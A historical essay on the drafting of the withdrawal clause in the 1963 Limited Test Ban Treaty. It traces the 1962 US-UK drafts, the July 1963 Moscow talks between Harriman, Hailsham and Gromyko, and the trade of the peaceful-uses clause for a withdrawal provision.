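# The withdrawal clause of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty: how it was drafted and what it suggests for AI agreements

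## The 1963 treaty and its withdrawal clause

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October. President Kennedy called it the first concrete result of eighteen years of American effort to limit the nuclear arms race. The three states, which the treaty calls its "Original Parties", opened it to every other country. The lawyer Egon Schwelb (1964), in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law*, counted 105 further signatories by the day it took effect. France and the People's Republic of China did not join.

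The treaty has only five articles, and the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reproduces them in full. Article IV is the withdrawal clause, the part of a treaty that sets out when and how a party may lawfully leave. It lets a party withdraw if that party decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, so clauses like it are called supreme-interests clauses. Later negotiators copied it. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences uses nearly the same words, which the Justice Department lawyers Yoo and Delahunty (2001) quote in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*.

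### What the treaty bans and what it leaves free

Under Article I, each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear test explosions in the three environments, at any place under its jurisdiction or control. The ban also covers "any other nuclear explosion", so a government cannot exempt an open-air explosion by calling it an engineering project. Some senators worried that these words might forbid the use of nuclear weapons in war. The State Department's legal adviser answered that they did not.

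The treaty also prohibits helping anyone else to test. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, read the article as barring any transfer of weapon materials or designs to a state that was testing, or proposing to test, in the three environments. The United States acted on that reading by refusing export licences for components of France's test programme, according to *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (Bechhoefer, 1973), a survey by a former State Department disarmament adviser.

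The treaty allows underground explosions only if they do not cause radioactive debris to be present outside the testing state's borders. Bechhoefer points out that without a condition like this, a government could have buried a device three feet down, covered it with loose dirt and polluted the air about as badly as before. The rule restricts small countries more than large ones. Debris from a leak in the middle of Siberia may all fall on Soviet soil, while the same leak in Panama would almost certainly cross a border.

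The choice of environments depended on what each side could observe from a distance, so the treaty bans explosions, in Schwelb's words, "where detection from outside the territory of the testing state is possible". Scientists from East and West studied the problem at Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). But a small underground explosion and a small earthquake look much alike on a seismograph, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit the site when the instruments left doubt.

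The two sides never agreed on how many inspection visits to allow. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 a year. It later lowered that to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three and suspected the inspectors of being spies. In 1959, 1961 and 1962 the West had proposed avoiding the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, and Moscow had refused each time. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would sign a treaty of that kind.

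According to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, the treaty provides for no international verification, and each party monitors the others by its own "national technical means". In practice this meant air sampling, seismic stations and, before long, satellites. A party could expect to notice an atmospheric test, but only after the bomb had gone off. The treaty also has no court or council of its own to deal with violations, and it does not bind countries that never joined. A government worried about violations or about tests by non-members therefore relied heavily on Article IV, the withdrawal clause.

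### Article IV, phrase by phrase

The article opens with "This Treaty shall be of unlimited duration," and the treaty has no expiry date or renewal conference. The International Law Commission (1963), the United Nations body of jurists that drafts codifications of international law, observed that treaties more often ran for a short first period, such as five or ten years, and then continued with a right to leave. The test ban was also hard to amend. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every original party, so Washington, Moscow and London each hold a veto. A government that came to regret the ban therefore could not wait for it to expire or count on changing its terms.

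Each party has the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". These words don't change the procedure, but they bear on the legal question of where the right comes from. A withdrawal clause can be read as granting the right, but the mention of sovereignty suggests that states already had it and the article only regulates its use. The Indian jurist P. Chandrasekhara Rao thought the phrase might have "far reaching effects on the general problem of withdrawal from international instruments". The German commentator Wilhelm Cornides suspected a more local purpose. East Germany, which the Western powers did not recognize as a state, was going to sign, and Cornides was sure the Russians had seen what "national sovereignty" would imply about its status. Schwelb reports both views.

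A party may leave "if it decides" that the conditions hold. This is the most generous part of the clause, since no other government has to agree and no conference has to meet. Rusk told the Senate that the United States would "answer to no tribunal" about that decision. Schwelb accepted this for Article IV but not for the rest of the treaty. States that disagreed about whether an explosion broke Article I still had a duty under the UN Charter to seek a peaceful settlement, and some states had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

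To withdraw, a party must decide that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardized its country's "supreme interests". The events need not be treaty violations. A test by a country outside the treaty could qualify, and perhaps so could a technical discovery. A crisis over Berlin or a trade dispute could not reasonably qualify, because the events must relate to nuclear explosions. A party would also find it hard to present ordinary progress at a rival's laboratory as extraordinary.

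Each party is the only judge of whether the clause's conditions are met, so it is debatable how much the clause restrains them. Critics in the Senate argued that it reduced the parties' commitments almost to zero. Ten years later, Bechhoefer thought this too harsh. He wrote that governments had flexibility for emergencies but were "not totally free to repudiate their obligations without incurring stigma". No party had withdrawn by then, which is some evidence for his view. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both kept improving their weapons through underground tests and had little need to test in the atmosphere.

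Finally, the departing party must give notice "to all other Parties to the Treaty three months in advance", and it stays bound during those three months. The article does not require it to name the events or defend its judgment of them. The notice period was short for its time. The International Law Commission proposed twelve months for treaties that allowed withdrawal only by implication, because it thought the other parties' interests needed the longer period.

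### Leaving, suspending and breaking

A state that wants to be free of a treaty can leave under the treaty's own terms, suspend or end it because another party has seriously violated it, or stop obeying it. Any of these could lead to the same nuclear test, but they are very different acts in law. The best guide to how lawyers saw them in the summer of 1963 is the set of draft articles that the International Law Commission finished in Geneva on 12 July, three days before the test ban talks opened in Moscow. The Commission's drafting committee included an American, a Soviet and a British jurist. The Commission sent the drafts to governments for comment and said that they mixed existing law with proposals for developing it. They were not binding.

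Leaving a treaty under its withdrawal clause is the simplest case. Under draft Article 38, a state that withdraws from a multilateral treaty by the treaty's own procedure is released from its obligations on the date the withdrawal takes effect. The other parties remain bound to one another. The withdrawing state has done no wrong and owes no compensation.

If a treaty has no such clause, a state generally may not leave on its own. Draft Article 39 made an exception where the treaty's character, together with either the circumstances of its conclusion or the parties' statements, showed that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal. Some members of the Commission had wanted silence to rule out withdrawal in every case, while others would have presumed a right to leave certain kinds of treaty, such as alliances. The compromise passed by 14 votes to 2, and Schwelb found that governments generally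 took the article to state existing law. An implied right to leave would have been hard to find in a test ban of unlimited duration whose preamble looks forward to ending all test explosions "for all time".

Suspension after a breach works differently because it depends on another state's conduct. The breach must be material, which draft Article 42 defined as an unfounded repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to carrying out any of its objects or purposes. Even then the treaty does not end automatically. The injured state may invoke the breach as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty, and if the accused state denies the breach, the two must try to settle the dispute peacefully. In a treaty among many parties, an injured state acting alone could suspend the treaty only between itself and the violator. The other parties all had to agree before the treaty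 could be ended altogether or suspended between the violator and all of them.

This remedy is close to useless for a test ban. If the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere, the United States could not test there in reply without also breaking its promise to Britain and a hundred other countries. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, took the broader view that a breach by one party justified withdrawal by any other, because each had promised not to test in return for the same promise from the rest. His argument was reasonable, but the Commission's draft did not include it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, moved closer to his view by letting any innocent party suspend a treaty for itself when a material breach radically changes every party's position.

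The debris rule also soon raised the question of what counts as a serious violation. On 15 January 1965 a Soviet underground test near Semipalatinsk leaked. Japan's weather bureau reportedly picked up more radioactivity from it than from China's atmospheric explosion of the previous October. The Soviet ambassador called the amount insignificant, and the head of the US disarmament agency told senators that there might have been "a technical violation". American tests leaked as well. Bechhoefer concludes that the two governments agreed to disregard such incidents, and notes that no party used them to withdraw under Article IV or to claim that a breach had released it from the treaty.

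A state that breaks the treaty by testing without notice or any legal ground remains bound by it and is answerable for the violation. The other parties gain whatever rights the law of breach gives them, but they lose the three months' warning required by Article IV, which they could have used to argue, bargain or prepare tests of their own.

### How the moratorium ended

The negotiators of 1963 had recently seen how a pause in nuclear testing could end without warning. From late 1958 the three powers had observed a moratorium based on public announcements rather than a treaty. The Soviet Union declared a halt at the end of March 1958. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the pause began after all three held a last round of tests that autumn. It lasted more than a year while diplomats in Geneva tried and failed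 to agree on a permanent ban. The three governments had never settled what would justify ending the moratorium or how much notice they had to give each other.

The moratorium on nuclear testing ended during a crisis over West Berlin. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of its published documents, dates the Soviet broadcast announcing a return to testing to 30 August 1961. Burr and Montford date the Soviet break with the moratorium to 1 September, the day of the first explosion. Bechhoefer describes the announcement and the test as simultaneous, but the gap of about two days makes little difference. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests. On 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered American underground testing to resume.

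Kennedy took much longer to decide whether to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted to resume them as the Soviet Union had, while other advisers feared the effect on opinion abroad, and Macmillan hesitated to lend Christmas Island for them. The American atmospheric series began on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. The two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

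### The negotiators and the Senate

The talks that produced the treaty opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and lasted ten days. W. Averell Harriman, Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs and a wartime ambassador to Moscow, led the US delegation. Adrian Fisher, a lawyer and the deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, accompanied him. Viscount Hailsham, the minister for science, led the British delegation. Khrushchev received the envoys on the opening day, and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then did most of the Soviet bargaining. Kennedy had instructed Harriman to seek the most comprehensive ban he could get and, if that failed, to settle for a ban in the three environments. The delegations started from a draft that the Western governments had put forward in August 1962, which already contained a narrower withdrawal clause.

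Harriman also needed a treaty that the Senate would approve. The US Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents can defeat a treaty when all 100 senators vote. Conservative Republicans had for years demanded an ironclad system of verification, and Burr and Montford judge that open opposition from the Joint Chiefs at the hearings would have doomed the administration's plans. On 21 July, while the Moscow talks were still under way, State Department officials held a special meeting in Washington to review objections that Congress might raise.

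## The 1962 Western draft: withdrawal only on stated grounds

The Western draft that the delegations worked from in Moscow was almost eleven months old. The United States and Britain had submitted it on 27 August 1962 to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a Geneva conference where the two blocs and eight non-aligned countries discussed arms control. They submitted two draft treaties that day, and the United States offered to sign either one. The comprehensive draft, ENDC/58, would have banned nuclear tests in every environment and set up an international commission to verify the ban. The partial draft, ENDC/59, was the four-page *Draft treaty* of the United Kingdom and United States (1962) that later went to Moscow. It would have banned tests only in the three environments and needed no inspectors. Its Article II, the peaceful-uses clause, would have allowed some nuclear explosions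 for engineering work.

Each draft had a withdrawal clause that listed the events a party could give as reasons for leaving. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, explained both clauses on 28 August at a private meeting with the British and Soviet delegates. His statement is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962).

### Where the two drafts came from

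The Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, said in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that by December 1960 the negotiators in Geneva had adopted a preamble, seventeen articles and two annexes of a treaty banning all tests. On 18 April 1961 the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty, which they sent to the United Nations with their *Letter dated 3 June 1961 from the Permanent Representatives* (1961). Dean called the comprehensive draft of August 1962 a complete revision of the April 1961 draft.

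The revision mainly concerned verification. William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained it to senators three weeks later in hearings published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962). The earlier system required many detection stations near possible test sites, and it was slow to build and very expensive. Since 1959 the Defense Department had spent about $90 million on a research programme called Vela, which showed that distant instruments could do more of the detection and that earthquakes resembling explosions were several times rarer in the Soviet Union than scientists had estimated. The United States could therefore accept fewer stations and inspection visits.

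President Kennedy and his advisers were prepared to accept the partial draft as a fallback if Moscow kept refusing inspection. Foster also saw a tactical advantage in it, because a Soviet government that rejected inspectors and then rejected a treaty without them would appear "wholly unreasonable". The negotiators kept the comprehensive draft's list of grounds for withdrawal, except the one concerning inspection.

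### The events that would justify leaving

As Dean described it, the partial draft let a party withdraw in three situations:

- The party believed that another party had violated the treaty.
- A state outside the treaty had tested nuclear weapons, and the party considered that the test jeopardized its own security.
- The party believed that a nuclear test had jeopardized its security, but nobody could identify the state responsible.

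The provision for unidentified tests covered cases that the other two did not. Instruments might detect an explosion over a remote ocean without showing who had caused it. A government could then prove neither that a party had broken the treaty nor that an outsider had tested, so without this provision it could not have withdrawn until it knew who was responsible.

The comprehensive draft also let a party withdraw if the arrangements for on-site inspection were not working and its national security was in jeopardy. An official of the international commission would certify tremors that instrument readings could not explain. The United States or Britain could then request an inspection on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union could request one on theirs, up to an annual quota. The host had to give the inspectors immediate access.

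This ground overlapped with the one for violations, because a government that turned inspectors away would already have broken the treaty. It probably mattered most for cases where inspection failed and no party was clearly at fault. The commission was to have fifteen members, four from the Western side, four from the Soviet bloc and seven from other countries, and such a body could plausibly have failed to run the system well.

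The list of events was narrow, but the withdrawing party decided for itself whether one of them had happened. Dean spoke of what a party "believes" and of danger "in the opinion of the withdrawing party". In this respect the Western text was no stricter than the final Article IV. The two texts differ in which events permit withdrawal and in what a government must do first.

Dean pointed out that a party could withdraw over a test by a country outside the treaty only if it also thought its own security was in danger. This condition would have restrained a government acting in good faith, but the other parties could not have enforced it. At the same meeting the chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, said that his country was testing only in reply to American, British and French tests, and that its security compelled it to do so. If France had stayed outside the treaty and kept testing, the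 Soviet Union could have made the same argument to justify leaving.

The draft's wording was even looser than Dean's summary. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev (2005) quote it as covering tests by a state outside the treaty in circumstances that "might jeopardize" the party's security. Bunn and Timerbaev, who had negotiated the 1968 non-proliferation treaty for the American and Soviet sides, suggest that the drafters had the Soviet Union in mind as the possible violator and China as the possible outsider. Foster told the senators that China would probably have some nuclear devices within one to three years if testing continued.

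Dean mentioned no security condition for withdrawal over a violation, and the text quoted by Bunn and Timerbaev refers simply to a party that "has not fulfilled its obligations". This wording did not require a material breach. The draft also had the same rule on underground debris as the final treaty, so even a small leak across a border could have given every other party a reason to start withdrawing.

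A party could not have withdrawn over other alarming developments, such as a rival making a breakthrough through underground testing or an outsider building a bomb but not yet exploding it. Every ground in the partial draft required a violation or a nuclear test that had already taken place.

### From the request to the exit

Before withdrawing, a government had to ask for a conference of the parties. If the conference met, the government had to present its reasons there. The purpose of the meeting was to "assess the significance of the situation", according to the draft text quoted by Bunn and Timerbaev.

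The conference could question and criticize, but Dean described no power to refuse permission. The withdrawing party could give formal notice when the conference ended or 60 days after requesting it, whichever came first, so the other governments could not keep a party in the treaty by staying away or prolonging the discussion.

Dean said that under the comprehensive draft, a withdrawal could take effect no earlier than 60 days after the depositary government, which keeps the treaty's official documents, received the notice. He gave no separate figure for the partial draft. Bunn and Timerbaev write that the partial draft required three months' notice, as the final treaty does. Dean's 60 days seems more likely to apply to both drafts, since he was speaking the day after submitting them and the other steps he described were the same.

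The table applies these intervals to the Soviet return to testing on 1 September 1961, which ended the moratorium. It gives the earliest date on which the United States could lawfully have tested in the atmosphere if the partial draft had been in force and Washington had asked for a conference that day.

| Procedure | Earliest notice | Earliest lawful test | Days after 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
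| Conference ends after 10 days, then 60 days' notice | 11 September 1961 | 10 November 1961 | 70 |
| Full 60-day wait, then 60 days' notice | 31 October 1961 | 30 December 1961 | 120 |
| Full 60-day wait, then three months' notice | 31 October 1961 | 31 January 1962 | 152 |
| Article IV of the 1963 treaty | 1 September 1961 | 1 December 1961 | 91 |

The Western procedure, with 60 days' notice, would have been faster than Article IV only if the conference finished within a month. A government would also have needed time to establish what had happened. Foster said that American monitors could examine the cloud from an atmospheric test once the wind had carried it out of the Soviet Union.

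The wait would have mattered less to the United States than the table suggests. The partial draft allowed underground tests, so Kennedy could still have resumed them within days, as he did. Even the slowest procedure in the table would have ended almost three months before the United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962.

### A deliberate delay and the right to prepare

Dean told the subcommittee that the procedure was meant to make any attempt to withdraw "a most serious act". A state should be able to leave only after carefully explaining why. The conference was the main way to achieve this, because a government would have to defend its judgment to the countries its departure would affect. The government might also learn something there, since the accused state could answer weak evidence of a violation before anyone had given notice.

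But these rules could delay only a government that intended to follow them. A government that wanted a military head start could prepare in secret and test without notice, as the Soviet Union had done in 1961. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that after a few years without preparations the United States could be perhaps 18 months behind in readiness to test. He said American laboratories had lost some of their energy during the moratorium because the scientists did not expect to test again. Soviet laboratories had kept working, and Moscow had begun preparing its tests before announcing that it would resume testing.

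The United States responded by keeping preparation lawful. Dean said that no test ban should stop a state from doing "laboratory and other work preparatory to testing", and he called such work a prudent precaution until there was more progress on disarmament. A party could therefore keep its test sites and scientists ready while the treaty was in force. If it decided to leave, it could use the conference and the notice period to get its devices into position, then test on the day its withdrawal took effect.

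Rusk made the same case in March 1963, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). He expected a ban to last only as long as both sides had an interest in it, and thought Soviet leaders would not hesitate to abandon it once they saw no further benefit. He argued that an announced American policy of staying ready would make a sudden Soviet exit less likely by reducing what Moscow could gain from it. On this reasoning, readiness would protect the United States even if Moscow ignored the withdrawal procedure.

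The right to prepare had a drawback, because the Soviet Union would have had it too. If American intelligence had seen test crews and equipment arriving at a Soviet site, Washington could not have treated this as a violation. It would have had no ground for withdrawal, and could not have requested a conference, until the first explosion. The final Article IV is less clear on this point, and a government could at least argue that massive preparations were "extraordinary events".

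### The Soviet reply in Geneva

Kuznetsov answered Dean at length on 28 August, but the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament contains no comment from him on withdrawal. He rejected the comprehensive draft because it still required on-site inspection, which he said the West wanted for military and political reasons unrelated to a test ban. He also rejected the partial draft, since it did not ban underground testing.

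He argued that banning tests in three environments would legalize them in the fourth. He also quoted Dean's remark of 17 August that small underground tests could bring large military results. He believed a partial ban would leave the West free to continue the arms race underground and compel the Soviet Union to do the same. Joseph Godber, the British delegate, replied that underground tests would be no more lawful than before, and would attract more criticism once the other kinds had stopped. Godber and Dean both asked Kuznetsov to take more time over the drafts.

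On the following day, Wednesday 29 August, Kuznetsov completed his rejection of both drafts and proposed that all nuclear tests stop by 1 January 1963, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Test-Ban Target* (1962). We can infer little about Moscow's view of the withdrawal clause from his silence on it, because a delegate who was refusing both treaties had no need to discuss how a party might leave them.

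## 15 to 17 July 1963: Moscow asks for no withdrawal clause

Harriman stopped in London on his way to Moscow and found that the British did not intend to press their own views. Harriman (1963), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, reported on 12 July that Macmillan would instruct Hailsham to support the American position in any disagreement. Hailsham had questions about the 1962 draft, which Harriman insisted on presenting to Khrushchev, but Hailsham acknowledged that his instructions were to accept any three-environment ban that Washington and Moscow agreed on. The decision about a withdrawal clause therefore lay with the Americans and the Soviets, although Hailsham made some of the best arguments for having one.

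### Khrushchev keeps France out of the text

Khrushchev received the two delegations in his Kremlin office on 15 July. He refused to allow even a single inspection, which left only a ban in the three environments to discuss. He then handed over two Soviet drafts, a short test ban treaty and a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which Moscow wanted signed together with the treaty. Harriman gave him the August 1962 draft and remarked that it was somewhat longer than the Soviet paper.

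The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting indicates that the Soviet test ban draft made France an original signatory. Hailsham objected that the French were not in the room. Khrushchev agreed to remove the reference, which he said was there only to draw attention to the problem. He did not make French participation a condition of agreement, but he reserved the Soviet position in case France stayed out. According to Harriman, in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, when Hailsham asked for clarification, Khrushchev promised that the text would contain no reservation about France but declined to say what the Soviet reservation was. It would depend partly on whether the French tested underground or in the atmosphere.

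Moscow thus had a condition for staying in the treaty that it would neither write down nor define.

Khrushchev was even less willing to discuss China. When Harriman first raised it, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. Harriman later said he wanted to talk before he left about what would happen when China exploded a bomb. Khrushchev replied that exploding a bomb was one thing and producing weapons another, and that so far only the United States and the Soviet Union had been able to afford to accumulate them.

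### Gromyko's case against a clause

On the afternoon of 16 July, Gromyko went through the Western draft and accepted much of it, including the rule on radioactive debris, the promise not to help other countries test, and the original parties' veto over amendments. He asked the West to drop two articles, the peaceful-uses clause and the withdrawal clause.

Gromyko objected to mentioning withdrawal in the treaty, though he did not deny that a party might one day want to leave. He said that any government, including his own, could imagine situations that would lead to "certain consequences". Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Gromyko wondered why the parties should refer to withdrawal and "so to speak, relish this possibility". Gromyko thought a clause would make a bad impression on the public and weaken the treaty, and he did not believe that any of the three governments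 wanted that.

Hailsham sympathized and agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. But Khrushchev and Gromyko had both said they would examine the situation if France kept testing, and other governments might have their own worries. Speaking as a lawyer, he thought that parties with such circumstances in mind should write them down now, even if the drafting was difficult. He added that the Western draft required notice, and that without such a rule there would be a danger of sudden withdrawal.

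Harriman said Washington would feel differently about the clause if Moscow could promise that China would join the treaty within a reasonable time or would not become a danger to mankind. Gromyko could give no assurances about China. He also rejected the comparison of China with France, which was already a nuclear power. Hailsham replied that Americans would no longer see a difference once China tested a nuclear weapon.

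The Western delegates could not answer for France either. They promised to talk to the French but offered no guarantee. When Gromyko observed that Hailsham knew the members of his own family best, Hailsham said that many of them were most charming but quite difficult. Each side was preparing to sign a treaty that an ally outside its control could undermine. Harriman wanted the withdrawal clause because nobody at the talks could guarantee that this would not happen.

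The delegates also discussed having no withdrawal clause. Hailsham understood Gromyko to be suggesting that each government publish its own interpretation of the treaty. Hailsham thought this better than nothing, and said he would rather have a treaty with this defect than no treaty. Harriman agreed that each party could conceivably list its reservations (the conditions on which it accepted the treaty), but thought the Senate would then probably add more, some of which could be "quite distasteful to USSR". He asked instead for a formula broad enough to cover all the American reservations, particularly about a Chinese test, without naming any country.

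### Harriman's "duration clause"

Gromyko opened the discussion on 17 July by again proposing that the West drop both articles. Harriman answered that the United States must have a withdrawal clause and that it mattered more than peaceful uses. The State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* reports that he called the clause "absolutely essential" but offered to phrase it positively and even rename it a "duration clause". He read out part of a new text and gave it to Gromyko as an American draft, because the British government had not had a chance to approve it. Hailsham had seen it before the meeting and suggested a change, which Harriman rejected.

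Gromyko said the substance had not changed. Hailsham defended the new text, arguing that every contract had limits, stated or implied, and that this one was especially good because it limited the right to withdraw. Both sides had already stated their reservations about France and China, which could not be secret. He thought the public would prefer a clause with limits. Gromyko replied that contracts often say nothing about duration or withdrawal.

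Gromyko then asked whether Washington was willing to drop the peaceful-uses clause. Harriman believed that it was, if Moscow accepted a withdrawal article. Gromyko also asked whether he had understood correctly that the Senate might object to a treaty without one. Harriman called this an understatement and said that approval would be more difficult and might be impossible. Gromyko proposed that they study both articles and return to them the next day.

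### What the American text would have allowed

Harriman and Fisher sent Washington the full wording in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. It began by stating that the parties expected the treaty to remain in effect indefinitely and all states to join, particularly those that might be able to carry out a prohibited explosion. This sentence referred to France and China without naming them, and it created no duty and no right to leave. Harriman reported in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* that on 22 July he had asked Gromyko whether similar language might be useful for the French problem.

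The text then gave two grounds on which a party would be "free to reconsider its position":

- The party determined that another party had failed to observe the treaty's terms.
- The party determined that any other state had done something that the treaty's parties had promised not to do.

Gromyko was largely right that the substance had not changed, since the 1962 draft also covered violations and tests by outsiders. But the second ground for withdrawal was now wider. A government no longer had to say that an outsider's test endangered its own security. The ground also covered more than tests, because Article I, as the drafting committee had agreed it that day, forbade "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a prohibited explosion anywhere. An outsider that helped another country test in the atmosphere would therefore have given every party a reason to leave.

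The American text omitted the 1962 draft's ground for withdrawal after an explosion that nobody could trace. A government could reasonably have argued that either a party or an outsider must have caused any such explosion, so one of the two grounds had to apply. Under the 1962 draft, it would not have needed that argument.

The second ground covered both sides' stated worries as long as the test was in the atmosphere. If China or France tested there, either side could start to withdraw. A French underground test would have counted only if its debris crossed a border, and a Chinese bomb, as under the 1962 draft, would not have counted until it exploded. Harriman had asked on 16 July for a formula that covered all of Washington's reservations. The text he produced a day later covered the Chinese test he had stressed, but few events the negotiators had not already foreseen.

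A party that wanted to leave had to consult the other parties and give at least 60 days' notice. Consultation replaced the conference in the 1962 draft, and the text did not specify its length or form. A new rule made notice valid only if the party gave it 60 to 120 days after "the determined date of the failure or action" on which the party relied.

The Soviet test of 1 September 1961 shows how this would have worked. If the treaty had been in force, an American notice citing that test would have had effect only if given from 31 October to 30 December 1961. With the minimum notice period, a notice on the first day would have freed the United States on 30 December, 120 days after the explosion, and a notice on the last day would have freed it on 28 February 1962. But each later Soviet test would have opened a new window, so the deadline would have mattered most after a single explosion.

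A party therefore could not leave any sooner than under the slowest version of the 1962 procedure with 60 days' notice. Harriman and Fisher did not explain the first 60 days, but that period would have given governments time to examine the evidence and consult each other before any notice began to run. Harriman explained the outer limit two days later, when he defended a similar rule. According to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, he wanted to prevent a party from citing a nuclear event in the distant past to justify withdrawing.

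Under such a deadline, a government still undecided on the 119th day might give notice simply to keep the option of withdrawing. The deadline also seems to run from the event rather than from its discovery, so if a party had hidden a test for four months, the others could no longer have withdrawn on that ground. They would have had to rely on the general law of breach or wait for another violation.

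On 16 July the Joint Chiefs of Staff had sent the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, their criteria for a limited ban, which are in the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). They wanted withdrawal procedures to be "uncomplicated and capable of execution without undue delay". They estimated that the Soviet Union could carry out occasional tests of up to 20 kilotons, 10 to 50 kilometres above remote parts of the southern hemisphere, with reasonable confidence that nobody would detect the tests or be able to prove them. Harriman's text was simpler than the conference procedure, but it required a wait of at least four months even after a flagrant violation, and its deadline favoured the kind of hidden test that worried the Chiefs.

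### Silence against a written exit

Gromyko and Hailsham both assumed that a government with a strong enough reason would leave. They disagreed about whether the treaty should admit this.

Gromyko had a point about public opinion, since a treaty that announces how its parties may abandon it does look less solid, as Senate critics soon complained. But his argument depended on governments keeping their doubts private, which his own did not intend to do. In the same session, he said that no government wanted a clause and repeated that Moscow would reconsider if France kept testing. On 22 July he reserved the right to issue a formal statement about this. If the Soviet Union published a reservation about France and the United States published one about China, the public would see the exceptions anyway, without agreed limits or a notice period.

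The governments could have avoided this only by reserving their positions in private. Hailsham ruled that out for Britain on 17 July, when he said Parliament would object more to secret understandings about withdrawal than to the lack of a clause.

His comparison with contracts was weaker. If every contract has implied limits, the parties can leave them unwritten, as Gromyko wanted. The argument about notice was stronger, because governments are unlikely to infer the same number of days from a text that gives none. The twelve months that the International Law Commission proposed for implied withdrawals could have filled the gap, but Gromyko showed no sign of accepting such a rule.

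Neither man spelled out that the two governments could also have read a silent treaty differently. Under the Commission's draft, a party generally had no right to withdraw from a treaty without a withdrawal clause. But Gromyko said on 19 July that a state compelled to withdraw by some extraordinary event would be absolutely free to do so, as an exercise of its sovereign rights. If the treaty had been silent, American lawyers would have looked for a breach or some other legal ground, while the Soviet government could have left at once and called it lawful. *Telegram From the Department of State*, sent to Harriman after the session of 19 July, suggested that he explain the Western distinction between the power to abrogate a treaty and a right to withdraw under its terms.

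Hailsham did better in the exchange, which is a little surprising given his own side's opinion of him. *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30* records that Duncan Wilson, a Foreign Office member of the British delegation, thought Hailsham had gone to Moscow with little more than a couple of hours of briefing and had been "elephantine" throughout. Wilson admired Harriman most but considered Gromyko's performance the most professional.

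Hailsham was right about the law, but that probably counted for less than the Senate did. He had already said that he could live without a clause and did not expect Britain to withdraw, so he had little to bargain with. Harriman could say that there might be no treaty at all. Pressing the point again on 18 July, he warned that the Senate would otherwise adopt a reservation that would cause Moscow more difficulty than a clause, according to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*. Gromyko could negotiate the wording of a clause but not of a Senate reservation. He produced a Soviet counter-draft at that session, and the next day he cited American requirements in Congress as a particular reason for it. The counter-draft also provided for advance notice, which he said took account of the Western request, so Hailsham's argument had some effect too.

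### The peaceful-uses clause as the price

Harriman had been hoping for the exchange that Gromyko explored on 17 July. In a telegram dated 16 July, the State Department had agreed to his plan to trade the peaceful-uses clause for an adequate withdrawal provision. It told him to make clear that a later amendment might restore peaceful uses. If the clause were dropped entirely, he also had to establish that Article I banned engineering explosions in the three environments. This mattered because the Soviet draft prohibited only weapons tests and so, as Hailsham had pointed out on 16 July, would have permitted explosions for peaceful purposes.

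The clause had two parts. The first allowed a peaceful explosion if all the original parties agreed to it, and the second referred to a more complicated formula that the West had not yet presented. On 16 July Harriman suggested he might find it easier to give up the second part if Gromyko accepted the first. Gromyko refused because the treaty already left out underground tests, and he thought another exception would make it look weaker still. He said the Soviet Union had no special interest in the matter and was not concerned whether such explosions would need its approval.

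Washington sent a second instruction on 17 July, asking Harriman to try to keep the first part because it would win additional support in Congress. Harriman replied in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had already tried and failed. He reported that Gromyko, "after much fencing", appeared to accept a withdrawal clause in return for dropping the peaceful-uses clause. They had not concluded the deal, but Gromyko's tone left the American delegation in little doubt about the outcome. Harriman was less confident about the timetable because he thought Moscow might delay the test ban to press the West on the non-aggression pact.

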